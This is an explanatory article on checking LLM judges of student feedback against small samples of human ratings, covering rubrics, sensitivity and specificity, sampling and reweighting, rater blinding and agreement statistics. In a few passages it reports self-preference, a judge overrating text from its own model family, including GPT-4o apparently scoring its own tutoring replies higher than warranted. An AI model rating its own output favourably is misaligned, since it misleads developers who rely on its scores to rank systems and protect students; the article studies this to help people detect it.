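# Checking LLM judges of educational feedback against a small sample of human ratings

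## What does it mean to validate an LLM judge of feedback?

Feedback on student work is information about how well a student has done a task and how the student could do it better. Examples include a comment in the margin of an essay and an on-screen hint after a program fails its tests. Feedback can help students learn, but bad feedback can set them back. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) cites a meta-analysis of 131 studies by Kluger and DeNisi. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.38 standard deviations, but 32% of the effects were negative.

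Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a comment for every student in a large course, but someone has to check whether the comments are any good. Counting the words they share with a teacher's comments is a poor test because, as *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out, there are many ways to write valid feedback. Paying people to read every comment is slow and expensive, so many researchers and companies have a second language model, the LLM judge, rate the comments instead.

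A developer validates an LLM judge by having people rate a sample of the same messages, then measuring how often the judge's ratings differ from theirs and in which direction. Burleigh (2025), in *LLM-As-A-Judge*, concludes from projects at The Learning Agency, an education organisation, that a judge's success depends on a clear rubric and on this kind of check. The check does not measure whether the feedback helps students learn. If teachers overvalue some kind of comment, a judge that matches them perfectly will overvalue it too.

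### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a pupil answers 35 to 52 − 27. The pupil's working, "7 − 2 = 5, 5 − 2 = 3", shows that they took the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A language model receives the question, the correct answer (25) and the pupil's working, and writes this feedback: "Good start! You borrowed a ten for the ones column but forgot to take it off the tens. Look at the tens again."

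The judge prompt contains the same question, answer and working, followed by the feedback message and a rubric (the written list of criteria and score levels). One criterion reads "The message names an error the pupil really made." The judge outputs "pass". A teacher who has not seen the judge's rating reads the working, notices that the pupil never borrowed anything, and enters "fail". The judge's mistake is easy to make, because forgetting to reduce the tens would also produce 35. On another criterion, "The message does not give away the answer", the judge and the teacher both give a "pass".

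The developer may have 10,000 such messages. The judge rates all of them, and teachers rate perhaps 100, which make up the validation sample. The judge's ratings of the other 9,900 are only as credible as the comparison on those 100.

Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline of this kind in *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, using 150 help requests from an online programming course at Aalto University in Finland. The requests came from students whose programs had failed automated tests. GPT-3.5 had written feedback on each request, and an experienced programming teacher had already rated that feedback. The researchers gave GPT-4, the judge, the problem description, a model solution, the student's program, the feedback and three criteria, and told it to answer only yes or no to each criterion. They chose the order of the criteria deliberately because each answer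 influences the next.

Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change the ratings. Scarlatos and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a short explanation before each yes or no, and got more accurate labels when they reversed two of their questions. For example, they asked whether the feedback made any incorrect statements, then flipped the answer. A developer therefore validates a model together with its prompt, and needs to repeat the check when the prompt changes.

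### Three rating formats

The simplest format is pass or fail on each criterion. Scarlatos and colleagues used five yes/no criteria for feedback on mathematics questions, and found during development that yes/no labels worked better than a graded scale. In one example, a student had to write 36 hours as a fraction of a week and stopped at 18/84 instead of simplifying to 3/14. The feedback was "It looks like you have simplified, but not fully." GPT-4 passed this feedback on three criteria, because it made no false statement, did not reveal the answer and diagnosed the error, and failed it on the other two, because it offered no suggestion and no encouragement.

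Researchers who want one score per message need a rule for combining the labels. Scarlatos and colleagues give an incorrect message a score of zero and score any other message by the share of the five criteria it meets, which is 0.6 here. Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, used a stricter rule for hints about faulty Python programs, counting a hint as good only if it passed all four of their criteria. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the fractions message would be bad. A validation study has to set the rule beforehand, since a judge can match human ratings well on single criteria but poorly on the combined score.

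An ordered score allows partial credit. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) rate feedback on short written answers from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, for a total of 0 to 10. On concealing the answer, a message earns 2 if it gives nothing away, 1 if it reveals part of the answer, and 0 if it reveals the whole answer or the exact missing piece. They first tried four levels, but raters could not reliably tell them apart. The total doesn't show where a message lost points, since a message can score 8 because it gave away the answer or because its guidance was vague and its wording stiff.

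The remaining format is a choice between two messages about the same piece of work. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech) used it with ten current and former staff of a university probability course. The evaluators saw the question, the student's response, a solution and two unlabelled feedback messages, and picked the message they preferred. They could also mark both as unfit for students. Without that option, a preference doesn't show whether either message is good enough to send. An LLM judge can make the same kind of choice, which gives a win rate rather than a pass rate.

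### The criteria and where they come from

Rubrics differ in wording but keep returning to five qualities. The table sets out how four of them name each quality.

| Quality of the message | Scarlatos and colleagues | Koutcheme and colleagues | Phung and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a real error | diagnostic | completeness, perceptivity | correct | identification |
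| Invents no error | correct | selectivity | correct | identification |
| Gives a usable next step | suggestion | none | informative | guidance |
| Does not reveal the answer | revealing | none | conceal | concealment |
| Suits the student in tone | positive | none | comprehensible (clarity only) | conversationality |

Criteria with similar names can require different things. Completeness requires feedback to name every issue in the student's program, while perceptivity requires only one, so feedback that catches one of two bugs fails completeness but passes perceptivity. Chen and colleagues also have a criterion for acknowledging what the student got right, which is not among the five.

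Much of this comes from two reviews of feedback research. Hattie and Timperley hold that feedback should close the gap between a student's present understanding and a goal, and that it must answer three questions: Where am I going? How am I going? Where to next? The criterion that feedback correctly identify a real error corresponds to "How am I going?", and the criterion that it give a usable next step corresponds to "Where to next?" Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, concludes that effective feedback needs both verification, a judgement of whether the answer is right, and elaboration, cues that lead toward a right one. She also advises teachers to be specific, to avoid threatening a learner's self-esteem, and not to let learners see answers before they have tried the problem. The criteria on tone and on not revealing the answer follow from this advice.

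Rubric criteria match the research on feedback only loosely in places. Hattie and Timperley report an average effect of only 0.14 for praise, among the weakest in their synthesis, and Shute recommends using it "sparingly, if at all". A criterion that requires only a positive tone can still reward empty praise. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving a bare "Good job" one point out of two for acknowledgment. Withholding the answer also has limits. Shute advises explicit, directive feedback for novices and struggling students, for whom a hint may not be enough, and Chen and colleagues confine their rubric to the first exchange with a student. If a rubric does not state which students and which attempt it covers, each rater and the LLM judge may assume something different.

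### Reference labels, sensitivity and specificity

To count a judge's errors, a study needs one human answer, called the reference label, for each message and criterion. Koutcheme and colleagues took this label from a single expert, while Chen and colleagues used the median of three raters' scores. The label is a working standard, and Koutcheme and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be right in some cases where the two disagree.

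For a pass/fail criterion, every message in the validation sample falls into one of four cells. Here are invented results for 100 subtraction messages on the criterion "names an error the pupil really made".

| | People pass (80) | People fail (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes (84)** | 76 | 8 |
| **Judge fails (16)** | 4 | 12 |

Sensitivity is the share of the messages people pass that the judge also passes, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of the messages people fail that the judge also fails, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The judge and the people agree on 88 of the 100 messages, but the judge passes 8 of the 20 that people fail. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa combine the four cells into a single number, so they don't show the two kinds of error separately. Researchers can put ordered scores in the same table by choosing a cut-off, such as 2 points for a pass, but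 sensitivity and specificity change with the cut-off.

### Three uses of a judge

How good these figures need to be depends on what the developer wants the judge for.

A judge can check each feedback message before the student sees it and withhold those that fail. Phung and colleagues built a similar check, using a simulated student instead of a judge with a rubric. GPT-3.5 simulates the student, and the system releases a hint written by GPT-4 only if the simulation indicates that the hint would help. They measure coverage, the share of cases in which the student gets a hint, and precision, the share of released hints that human experts rate as good. A stricter check usually raises precision and lowers coverage.

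In the subtraction table, the judge would release 84 messages, 8 of them bad, so about one released message in ten would mislead a pupil. That proportion depends on the feedback model as well as the judge. If a weaker model wrote 1,000 messages and half were bad, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would release 475 good ones and 200 bad ones, so about three released messages in ten would mislead a pupil. Koutcheme and colleagues state that their results give no "per-feedback" guarantee, and they advise against using an LLM judge to approve individual messages for students.

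**Estimating how often a system's feedback is good.** No single rating matters here, only the total. The obvious estimate is the judge's pass rate, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why it is generally off. The judge passes some good messages and some bad ones, so

expected pass rate = (true share good × sensitivity) + (true share bad × (1 − specificity)).

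If 80% of messages are good, the subtraction judge's pass rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%, which is four points too high. If 50% are good, the pass rate is 67.5%, which is 17.5 points too high. If about 89% are good, the wrongly passed and wrongly failed messages cancel out and the pass rate is correct, but the judge still passes 40% of the bad messages. A close match between the judge's pass rate and the human one can therefore support using the judge to estimate the share of good messages in a similar set, but it doesn't support letting the judge approve individual messages.

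**Ranking systems.** A developer may only want to know whether system A writes better feedback than system B. Koutcheme and colleagues think a judge may be suitable for such comparisons, preferably alongside human ratings. This is plausible because, if the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the measured gap between them shrinks but the better system still scores higher. Suppose 80% of A's messages are good and 75% of B's. The subtraction judge passes 84% of A's and about 81% of B's, so it is too lenient to estimate the quality of either system but still ranks A higher.

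The judge can rank systems in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose B's bad messages are more fluent, and the judge's specificity on them is 30% instead of 60%. The judge then passes about 89% of B's messages and 84% of A's, so the worse system ranks higher. A validation sample drawn only from A would not reveal this problem. A judge that overrates text from its own model family, known as self-preference, can reverse a ranking in the same way.

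For this reason, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, considers comparing models more error-prone than estimating the quality of one model. His evidence comes from exam-style questions, not feedback. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers from one model and 1.09 for answers from another, where 1 means the judge is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the harder of his two subjects, a comparison that assumed equal error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. To check whether a judge can rank systems, people therefore have to rate messages from each system in the comparison.

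### Why validation samples are small

For all these reasons, large samples are better, but most published samples are small. Scarlatos and colleagues had GPT-4 label 12,000 feedback messages and checked it on 80 messages with two sets of human ratings. Woodrow and colleagues call blind evaluation by teachers the most reliable way to tell whether feedback matches what teachers want, but also "time-intensive". Each of their ten evaluators read 60 pairs of messages. Chen and colleagues had three raters score 360 messages on five criteria, which comes to 5,400 scores. Before rating most of the messages, the raters did three practice rounds of 20 messages each and met after each round to settle disagreements.

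Rating feedback takes longer than reading it because the rater also has to check the student's work. The comment about borrowing a ten, for example, sounds right to anyone who has not looked at the pupil's working. To judge whether feedback on a faulty program names every issue, the rater must first find every issue. Assuming a modest four minutes per message, one rater needs 20 hours for 300 messages, and a second rater doubles the total. Raters also need to know the subject and the mistakes its students usually make, and many people who do are busy teaching the course.

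## How should the sample be drawn and rated?

A developer with the budget for a few hundred ratings has to decide which messages people will rate and what the raters will see. The developer first defines the population of messages, then draws the sample, trains the raters, hides the source of each message, collects independent ratings, combines them into reference labels, and only then looks at the LLM judge's ratings. Care in the later steps rarely makes up for an early mistake. For example, collecting more ratings from a badly drawn sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

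### Defining the population

The population is the full set of messages the developer wants the result to describe. For the subtraction feedback, it might be every message that one model wrote, with one prompt, on pupils' first attempts during one term. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises a common shortcut in which experts rate a convenience sample and the judge takes over if agreement passes some threshold. If the sample came entirely from a pilot class, the result describes only that class.

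An agreement figure can also mislead when the sample mixes feedback written by people and by models. In the study by Chen and colleagues, nine teaching assistants wrote 270 of the 360 messages and an OpenAI model wrote the other 90, so agreement over all 360 mostly reflects how the judge handles feedback written by people. A developer who wants to use the judge on model-written feedback needs the agreement figure for those 90 messages.

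### Random sampling, and sampling by task or model

In a simple random sample, every message has the same chance of selection, so any rate in the sample estimates the corresponding rate in the population. The drawback is that the sample will contain few messages of any rare type. If the judge flags 10% of messages as bad, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten flagged ones.

A developer can instead split the messages into groups by task or by the model that wrote them, and draw at random within each group, which guarantees that every group appears. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models respond when a user disputes their answers. For human labelling, they drew 320 of 32,340 responses, spread over models, tasks and subject areas. That is about 23 per model, enough to notice if the judge fails badly on one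 model but too few to compare its error rates between models. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which uses LLM judges to score formulas written by nine models, took 15 items from each model for every score it validated. Otherwise, models that produce many borderline answers would have dominated the sample.

Spreading the sample over tasks also matters because messages about the same task tend to resemble each other, so 100 messages on five tasks are less informative than 100 messages on fifty. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a similar choice in an evaluation of search systems, where the organisers had people check only the first source cited for each sentence so that the budget would cover more topics.

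Grouping items by task or model can also save a few ratings, but the better reason to do it is to make sure each task or model is covered. In an example in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), where people coded 30% of the items, grouping cut the variance of the estimate by 16–19% compared with simple random sampling. The higher figure required information that would be available only if people coded every item. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings in groups where the judge predicts them poorly. In Kim's calculations, this saves up to 12.9% of the ratings when the judge is far better on one group than the other, and barely 2% when the difference is moderate.

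### Sampling by the judge's own verdict

To get enough flagged messages, many developers have people rate equal numbers of passed and flagged messages. Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 messages and flags 100. People rate 50 from each group and find 5 bad messages among those passed and 30 among those flagged.

| | Messages | Rated | Found bad | Each rated message represents | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
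| **Judge passes** | 900 | 50 | 5 | 18 messages | 90 |
| **Judge flags** | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 messages | 60 |

People rated half of the messages the judge flagged but only one in eighteen of those it passed, so the sample contains too few of the bad messages the judge missed. In the sample, the judge caught 30 of 35 bad messages, or 86%. Counting each flagged message twice and each passed message 18 times gives about 150 bad messages, of which the judge caught 60, so its sensitivity is about 40%.

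Reweighting also raises sensitivity from 69% (45 of 65) to 95% (810 of 850) and lowers the estimated share of bad messages from 35% to 15%. Overall agreement rises from 75% to 87%, even though the judge turns out to miss most of the bad messages. The share of the judge's passes that are good (90%) and the share of its flags that are bad (60%) need no reweighting, because each comes from a single group.

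Reweighting works here because the developer drew messages at random within each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same rule to groups formed by a model's stated confidence. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, because sampling is random within each group and each group is weighted by its size.

In medicine, the same distortion arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in selected patients. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, call it partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical case with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among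 patients with a biopsy, the scan therefore caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. A standard correction by Begg and Greenes, explained in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, assumes that patients without a biopsy have the same cancer rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. On that assumption, the scan caught only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The assumption is doubtful for patients, who can refuse a biopsy, but it is safe for feedback messages if the ones to be rated are selected at random.

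The medical paper's full title warns that the corrections are inadequate "when there are few false negatives", and this also applies to feedback. In the worked example, the estimate of the judge's specificity depends heavily on the 5 bad messages that raters found among those the judge passed. It would be 53% if they had found 3 and 29% if they had found 8.

With the rates in this example, rating 80 passes and 20 flags gives an estimate of specificity with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 9 percentage points. The standard error is about 10 points with 50 passes and 50 flags, and about 12 with a simple random sample of 100 messages. The even split is more useful when the developer wants to know how often the judge's flags are right.

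### An audit of generative search

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) balanced their samples in this way in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*. They collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a YouTube video, and had three LLM judges decide whether the video supported each claim. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged between 3.8% and 6.0% of claims, depending on the subject area. One person then labelled 102 claims and another labelled 101. Gemini 3 Flash had flagged about half of the claims in each sample. The three judges agreed with the human labels on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims.

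These percentages describe the balanced samples, not the full set of 11,943 claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims in the second sample, but its detection rate on the full set could be much lower. The claims it passed made up only about 50 of the 101 in the sample, while they make up about 95% of the full set. If 2% of all the claims it passed were unsupported, a random 50 of them would still contain no unsupported claims more than a third of the time. In every 1,000 claims, the judge would then catch about 45 unsupported ones and miss 19, a detection rate of 70%.

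Estimates for the other two judges need the same weights, because Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts determined each claim's chance of selection. GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as Gemini 3 Flash, so more than half of its flags fell on claims that Gemini 3 Flash had passed. The samples include only a small share of those claims.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello explain how they balanced the samples, and they released the human labels, so others can reweight the results. They warn readers not to treat the rates from a separate balanced sample as population estimates, but they give no such warning about the judges' agreement figures. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also spread its items over the judge's score levels, but it states that its agreement figures describe the validation sample and not the raw output.

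### Training raters and hiding the source

Untrained raters fill gaps in the rubric with their own definitions, which makes it hard to tell a judge's error from an unclear criterion. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled emotions in text by intuition, without definitions. They agreed with each other about as often as with the model, 70–80% of the time, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors.

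The final comparison should exclude messages rated in practice rounds. Chen and colleagues calculated agreement over all 360 messages, including 60 from practice rounds, when the raters were still discussing scores and revising the rubric. The 300 messages rated afterwards, without discussion, are a cleaner test.

Raters need to see the question and the student's work, but they should not be told who or what wrote the feedback. A rater who knows that a teacher wrote a message may rate it more generously. Chen and colleagues hid the source, but length may have revealed it, because the model's messages averaged 61 words while seven of the nine teaching assistants averaged fewer than 40. When style could reveal the source in this way, the developer can ask raters to guess it afterwards, then report how often they were right.

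The raters should not see the judge's verdicts or know how many flagged messages the sample contains. Someone who expects half the messages to be bad may go looking for faults. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* removed model names and judge labels from the rating sheets and shuffled the items.

### Collecting and combining the ratings

Each rater should work alone. If two raters confer, their agreement is not evidence that the criterion is clear, since one may have persuaded the other. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, the second annotator saw neither the first annotator's labels nor the judge's.

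The developer should also choose the rule for combining ratings before seeing any results, because the rule affects them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the same model answers with those of individual human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.08 higher on average with the majority vote.

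Once the reference labels are final, the developer can look at the judge's ratings. A fair recheck of the labels includes a random set of the messages on which the people and the judge agree, as well as those on which they disagree, and the raters should not know which are which. If they recheck only the disagreements, every label they change on a pass/fail criterion will then match the judge's rating, and mistakes that both the people and the judge made will go unnoticed.

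### Raters who see a model's labels first

Showing raters a model's labels and asking them to correct the mistakes seems efficient. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this approach in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, who marked the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a model. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

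The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

Labels influenced by GPT-4's suggestions also looked more reliable. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's suggested labels 8% of the time when they worked unaided, and 38% when the interface had highlighted those labels. High agreement among raters therefore doesn't show that their labels are free of the model's influence. The suggestions didn't save time, although annotators who saw them had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

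*Divide, Cache, Conquer*, by contrast, found that hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. That comparison involved two annotators and a first batch of 40 text fragments, so it is much weaker evidence than the larger experiment. Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers on a subjective task, and acknowledge that experts may be harder to sway. Even so, the possible inflation in agreement is large enough that a validation study should hide the labels.

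### Prompts tuned on the validation sample

The agreement figure can also be too high if a developer compares the judge with people, adds instructions to the prompt to fix its mistakes, and compares again on the same messages. Some of the new instructions improve the judge generally, but others only fix its ratings of those messages, and the final figure includes both effects.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 rated items and a DeepSeek model to tune a prompt for judging whether text was faithful to its source data, then tested the prompt on 108 held-out items, which played no part in tuning. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 on the tuning items to 0.350 on the held-out ones. With the same prompt, a Kimi model scored 0.712 on the tuning items and 0.711 on the held-out ones, so DeepSeek's score probably did not fall because the held-out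 items were harder.

Choosing a judge is also a form of tuning. If a developer tries six models and keeps the one that agrees most with human raters, part of its lead may be due to luck. Chen and colleagues chose their judge from three models using 15 of their 360 messages, too few to matter much. The same practice would matter more with a validation sample of 50.

A developer with 100 rated messages might use 30 to tune the prompt and hold out the other 70 to test it. All messages about the same student answer should go in the same part, since an instruction written to fix one would probably help with the others. Any examples included in the judge's prompt have to come from the tuning part. If the developer changes the prompt after seeing the held-out results, those messages become tuning data and the next check needs new ones.

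### More messages or more raters per message?

A budget of 300 ratings covers 300 messages with one rater each, or 100 messages with three. Recent studies of this trade-off disagree, partly because they measure different things.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjective material to simulate how reliably different splits between items and raters per item would reveal a difference between two models. Totals of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough, almost always with more than ten raters per item, but the best split depended on the measure. Summarizing the work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more items when the target is the majority label, and more raters per item when it is the full range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance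 Testing?* (2024) found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item gave more reproducible results than fewer.

By contrast, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers to test descriptions of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to, and found that one or two raters per input worked best for most budgets. Checking feedback against a pass/fail reference label is closer to this and the majority-label case than to measuring a range of opinion. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for LLM judges, likewise needs more items when labels are binary or when each item has few ratings.

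It is better to rate more messages once each than fewer messages several times, but only if single ratings are fairly accurate. Suppose 10% of messages are bad and each rater mislabels 10% of messages at random. One rater working through 300 messages correctly fails 27 of the 30 bad ones and wrongly fails 27 of the 270 good ones. A perfect judge would fail only 27 of those 54 messages, so its measured specificity would be 50%. With three raters and a majority vote on 100 messages, the same judge would score about 79%. Adding more messages with one rating each would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would stay near 50%.

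Raters' individual habits cause a further problem, since a strict rater is strict on every message. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the number of raters needed. For one set of toxicity ratings, the best number per item rose from 9 to 20.

Without a second rater, the developer can't see which feedback messages people disagree about. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined human ratings of commit messages, the notes programmers write about changes to code. Raters disagreed substantially on nearly half of the messages, but the overall agreement score didn't show this.

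For a pass/fail criterion, a sensible default is to have two people rate each message and a third rate only the messages they disagree on. This gives the same labels as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. With the 10% error rate above, the first two raters would disagree on 18% of messages, so 300 ratings would cover about 137 messages instead of the 100 covered with three raters each. If raters rarely disagree, a developer can follow Alnasser and colleagues, who had one expert label all 320 responses and a second label 100 of them.

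### What a report has to state

If a report says "86% of bad messages caught", readers need the four counts and the group sizes of 900 and 100 to work out that the true figure is nearer 40%. Even people who read papers closely find vague descriptions hard to use. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-processing papers report human annotation, the human coders gave matching answers 79.2% of the time.

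A report on a validation study should therefore give:

- the population: which courses, tasks, student attempts and feedback models it covers, and which messages the developer excluded
- how the developer drew the sample, with the number of messages available and the number rated in each group, and the weights used
- who the raters were, how they trained, and whether practice messages count in the results
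- what the raters could see, including any model's labels
- how many people rated each message, how often they agreed before any discussion, and the rule for combining their ratings
- the judge model and its exact prompt, and which messages the developer used to choose or adjust them
- for each criterion, the full table of human labels against judge ratings, in raw counts as well as reweighted ones.

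## Whose judgement should the LLM judge be compared with?

The same judge can look good or bad depending on who supplies the reference labels. If a judge matches a course's teachers on 88 of 100 messages, the developer can say it rates roughly as they do. Students might still disagree with both, and the messages that the judge and teachers approve might not help anyone learn.

### Five possible references

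| Reference | What close agreement would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | The judge applies the rubric as this expert does | Whether another expert would agree |
| Majority or median of a panel | The judge matches the panel's usual verdict | How divided the panel was, and how well one more rater would have matched it |
| Each rater separately | The judge agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with each other | Whether the raters are right |
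| Students | The judge picks out messages that students find useful | Whether the messages are accurate |
| Measured learning | Students learn more from feedback that the judge rates higher | Which individual messages helped |

A single expert is the cheapest reference, but experts can differ widely. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared pairs of short tutoring dialogues, one by a human tutor and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. One question was which tutor gave better scaffolding, meaning support that helps a learner take the next step. Five educators read the same 30 pairs. One preferred the model's scaffolding in 27 pairs, and another in only 12. An LLM judge that matched one of these two perfectly would disagree with the other on at least 15 pairs.

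Using a panel's majority or median rating reduces the effect of such individual habits. It also hides them, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label. A developer can recover some of this information by reporting the judge's agreement separately for messages on which the teachers agreed and those on which they split. If most of the judge's errors fall on messages that also divided the teachers, the criterion may be at fault. Errors on messages where the teachers agreed are harder to attribute to the criterion.

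The feedback is for students, and their opinions are easy to collect. In a survey described in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 93% of students rated a language model's feedback on statistics tasks as rather or very useful. However, a student who has just made an error is in a poor position to notice when the feedback describes it wrongly. For example, a pupil who never borrowed a ten in a subtraction might well accept a comment that they forgot to take it off the tens column.

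Measured learning is the outcome that matters most, but it can't provide a label for each message, because nobody can observe what the same student would have learned without that message. Researchers can only compare groups of students who received different feedback, so they can use learning data to test a rubric, a group of raters or a whole feedback system, but not a single rating.

### Human agreement as the benchmark

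How much agreement a judge needs depends on how well people agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* measured agreement among three human ratings per item, then replaced one of the three with a model's rating and measured again. On a set of moral judgements, agreement among people was only 0.38, and substituting one Gemini model's ratings raised it to 0.45. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and even the best of 11 models lowered it to 0.61. The Gemini model therefore agreed with the human raters at least as well as they agreed with each other, while the best model on the loneliness data did not, even though 0.61 is higher than 0.45.

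A validation report therefore needs to give the agreement among human raters alongside the judge's agreement with them, calculated with the same statistic on the same messages. It needs both figures for each criterion, since teachers may agree closely on whether a message reveals the answer but hardly at all on whether its tone suits the student.

When two human raters disagree, either may have made a mistake, so an LLM judge that makes fewer mistakes can agree with each rater more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose two equally good raters correlate at 0.50 and their errors are independent. A judge that perfectly tracked what they have in common would correlate with each of them at the square root of 0.50, or about 0.71, and no judge could be expected to reach 1.

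Nor does high agreement show that the raters are right, since they can share a mistaken preference.

### When the raters barely agree

Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small language model to tutor students in mathematics and had GPT-4o score its replies against a rubric. To check the scores, two volunteer university students rated replies at 50 points in ten tutoring dialogues. At each point they saw, in random order, one possible next reply from a human tutor, one from GPT-4o and one from the trained model. Without knowing which was which, they gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 10.

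The two annotators' scores correlated with each other at only 0.15, while GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.27 on average. The 0.27 is the mean of GPT-4o's separate correlations with each annotator, so it isn't inflated by averaging the human scores first.

The correlation of 0.27 is significantly above zero, which is evidence that GPT-4o responded to something the annotators also valued. It does not show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a person, because with 150 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between annotators runs from about 0 to 0.30, which includes 0.27. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the replies come from only ten dialogues and replies from the same dialogue resemble each other.

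The figures are also consistent with GPT-4o being anything from a mediocre judge to an excellent one. A standard way to allow for noisy raters is to divide the judge's correlation with them by the square root of their correlation with each other. The result here is 0.27 ÷ √0.15, or about 0.70, which would make GPT-4o a fairly good judge of whatever the annotators had in common. But if the annotators' true correlation with each other were 0.30, the result would be 0.49, and if it were 0.07, the result would be above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. What the annotators had in common might also be a preference for longer replies rather than an ability to recognise good teaching.

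Noisy ratings are more useful for comparing averages, where random errors partly cancel out, than for judging single replies. The annotators gave the human tutors' replies an average of 7.36, GPT-4o's 8.07 and the trained model's 8.55, and the trained model's lead over both was statistically significant. GPT-4o scored a larger set of replies and gave its own about the same average as the trained model's, 9.40 against 9.37. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own replies. Although the two annotators hardly agreed on single replies, their averages still gave some reason to doubt the judge's ranking of systems.

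If human agreement is this low, the developer should find out why before tuning the judge. The raters may need training, the rubric may be vague, or one rater may care most about accuracy and the other about encouragement, which an overall score would not show.

### Why an averaged score flatters the judge

Many studies measure how well the judge agrees with the average of several raters, then compare that with how well pairs of raters agree with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because each rater's score includes some random error and averaging cancels part of it. The average is therefore easier to match than any one person's scores.

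For equally good raters with independent errors, the size of the advantage follows from a formula. If any two raters correlate at *r*, one more rater of the same quality correlates with the mean of *k* raters at

*r* × √(*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)).

With *r* = 0.50 and three raters, this is 0.50 × √(3 ÷ 2), or about 0.61. A judge that is only as good as one more human rater would therefore appear better than the humans, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with their 0.50.

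The opposite mistake is to compare each rater with an average that includes that rater's own scores. This makes the raters look better than they are, since each rater's own scores make up a third of the average. The table shows the results for a judge and three raters who are all equally good.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | 0.50 |
| The judge with one rater | 0.50 |
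| The judge with the mean of all three raters | 0.61 |
| One rater with the mean of all three, including that rater | 0.82 |
| The judge, or one rater, with the mean of the other two raters | 0.58 |

Only two kinds of comparison treat the judge and the raters alike. The developer can measure how well the judge agrees with each rater separately and compare this with how well the raters agree with each other. Or they can compare the judge and one rater each with the mean of the remaining raters' ratings.

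Majority votes have the same effect on pass/fail labels. If each rater mislabels 10% of messages at random, two raters agree on 82% of messages. A judge with the same error rate agrees with the majority vote of three raters on about 88%.

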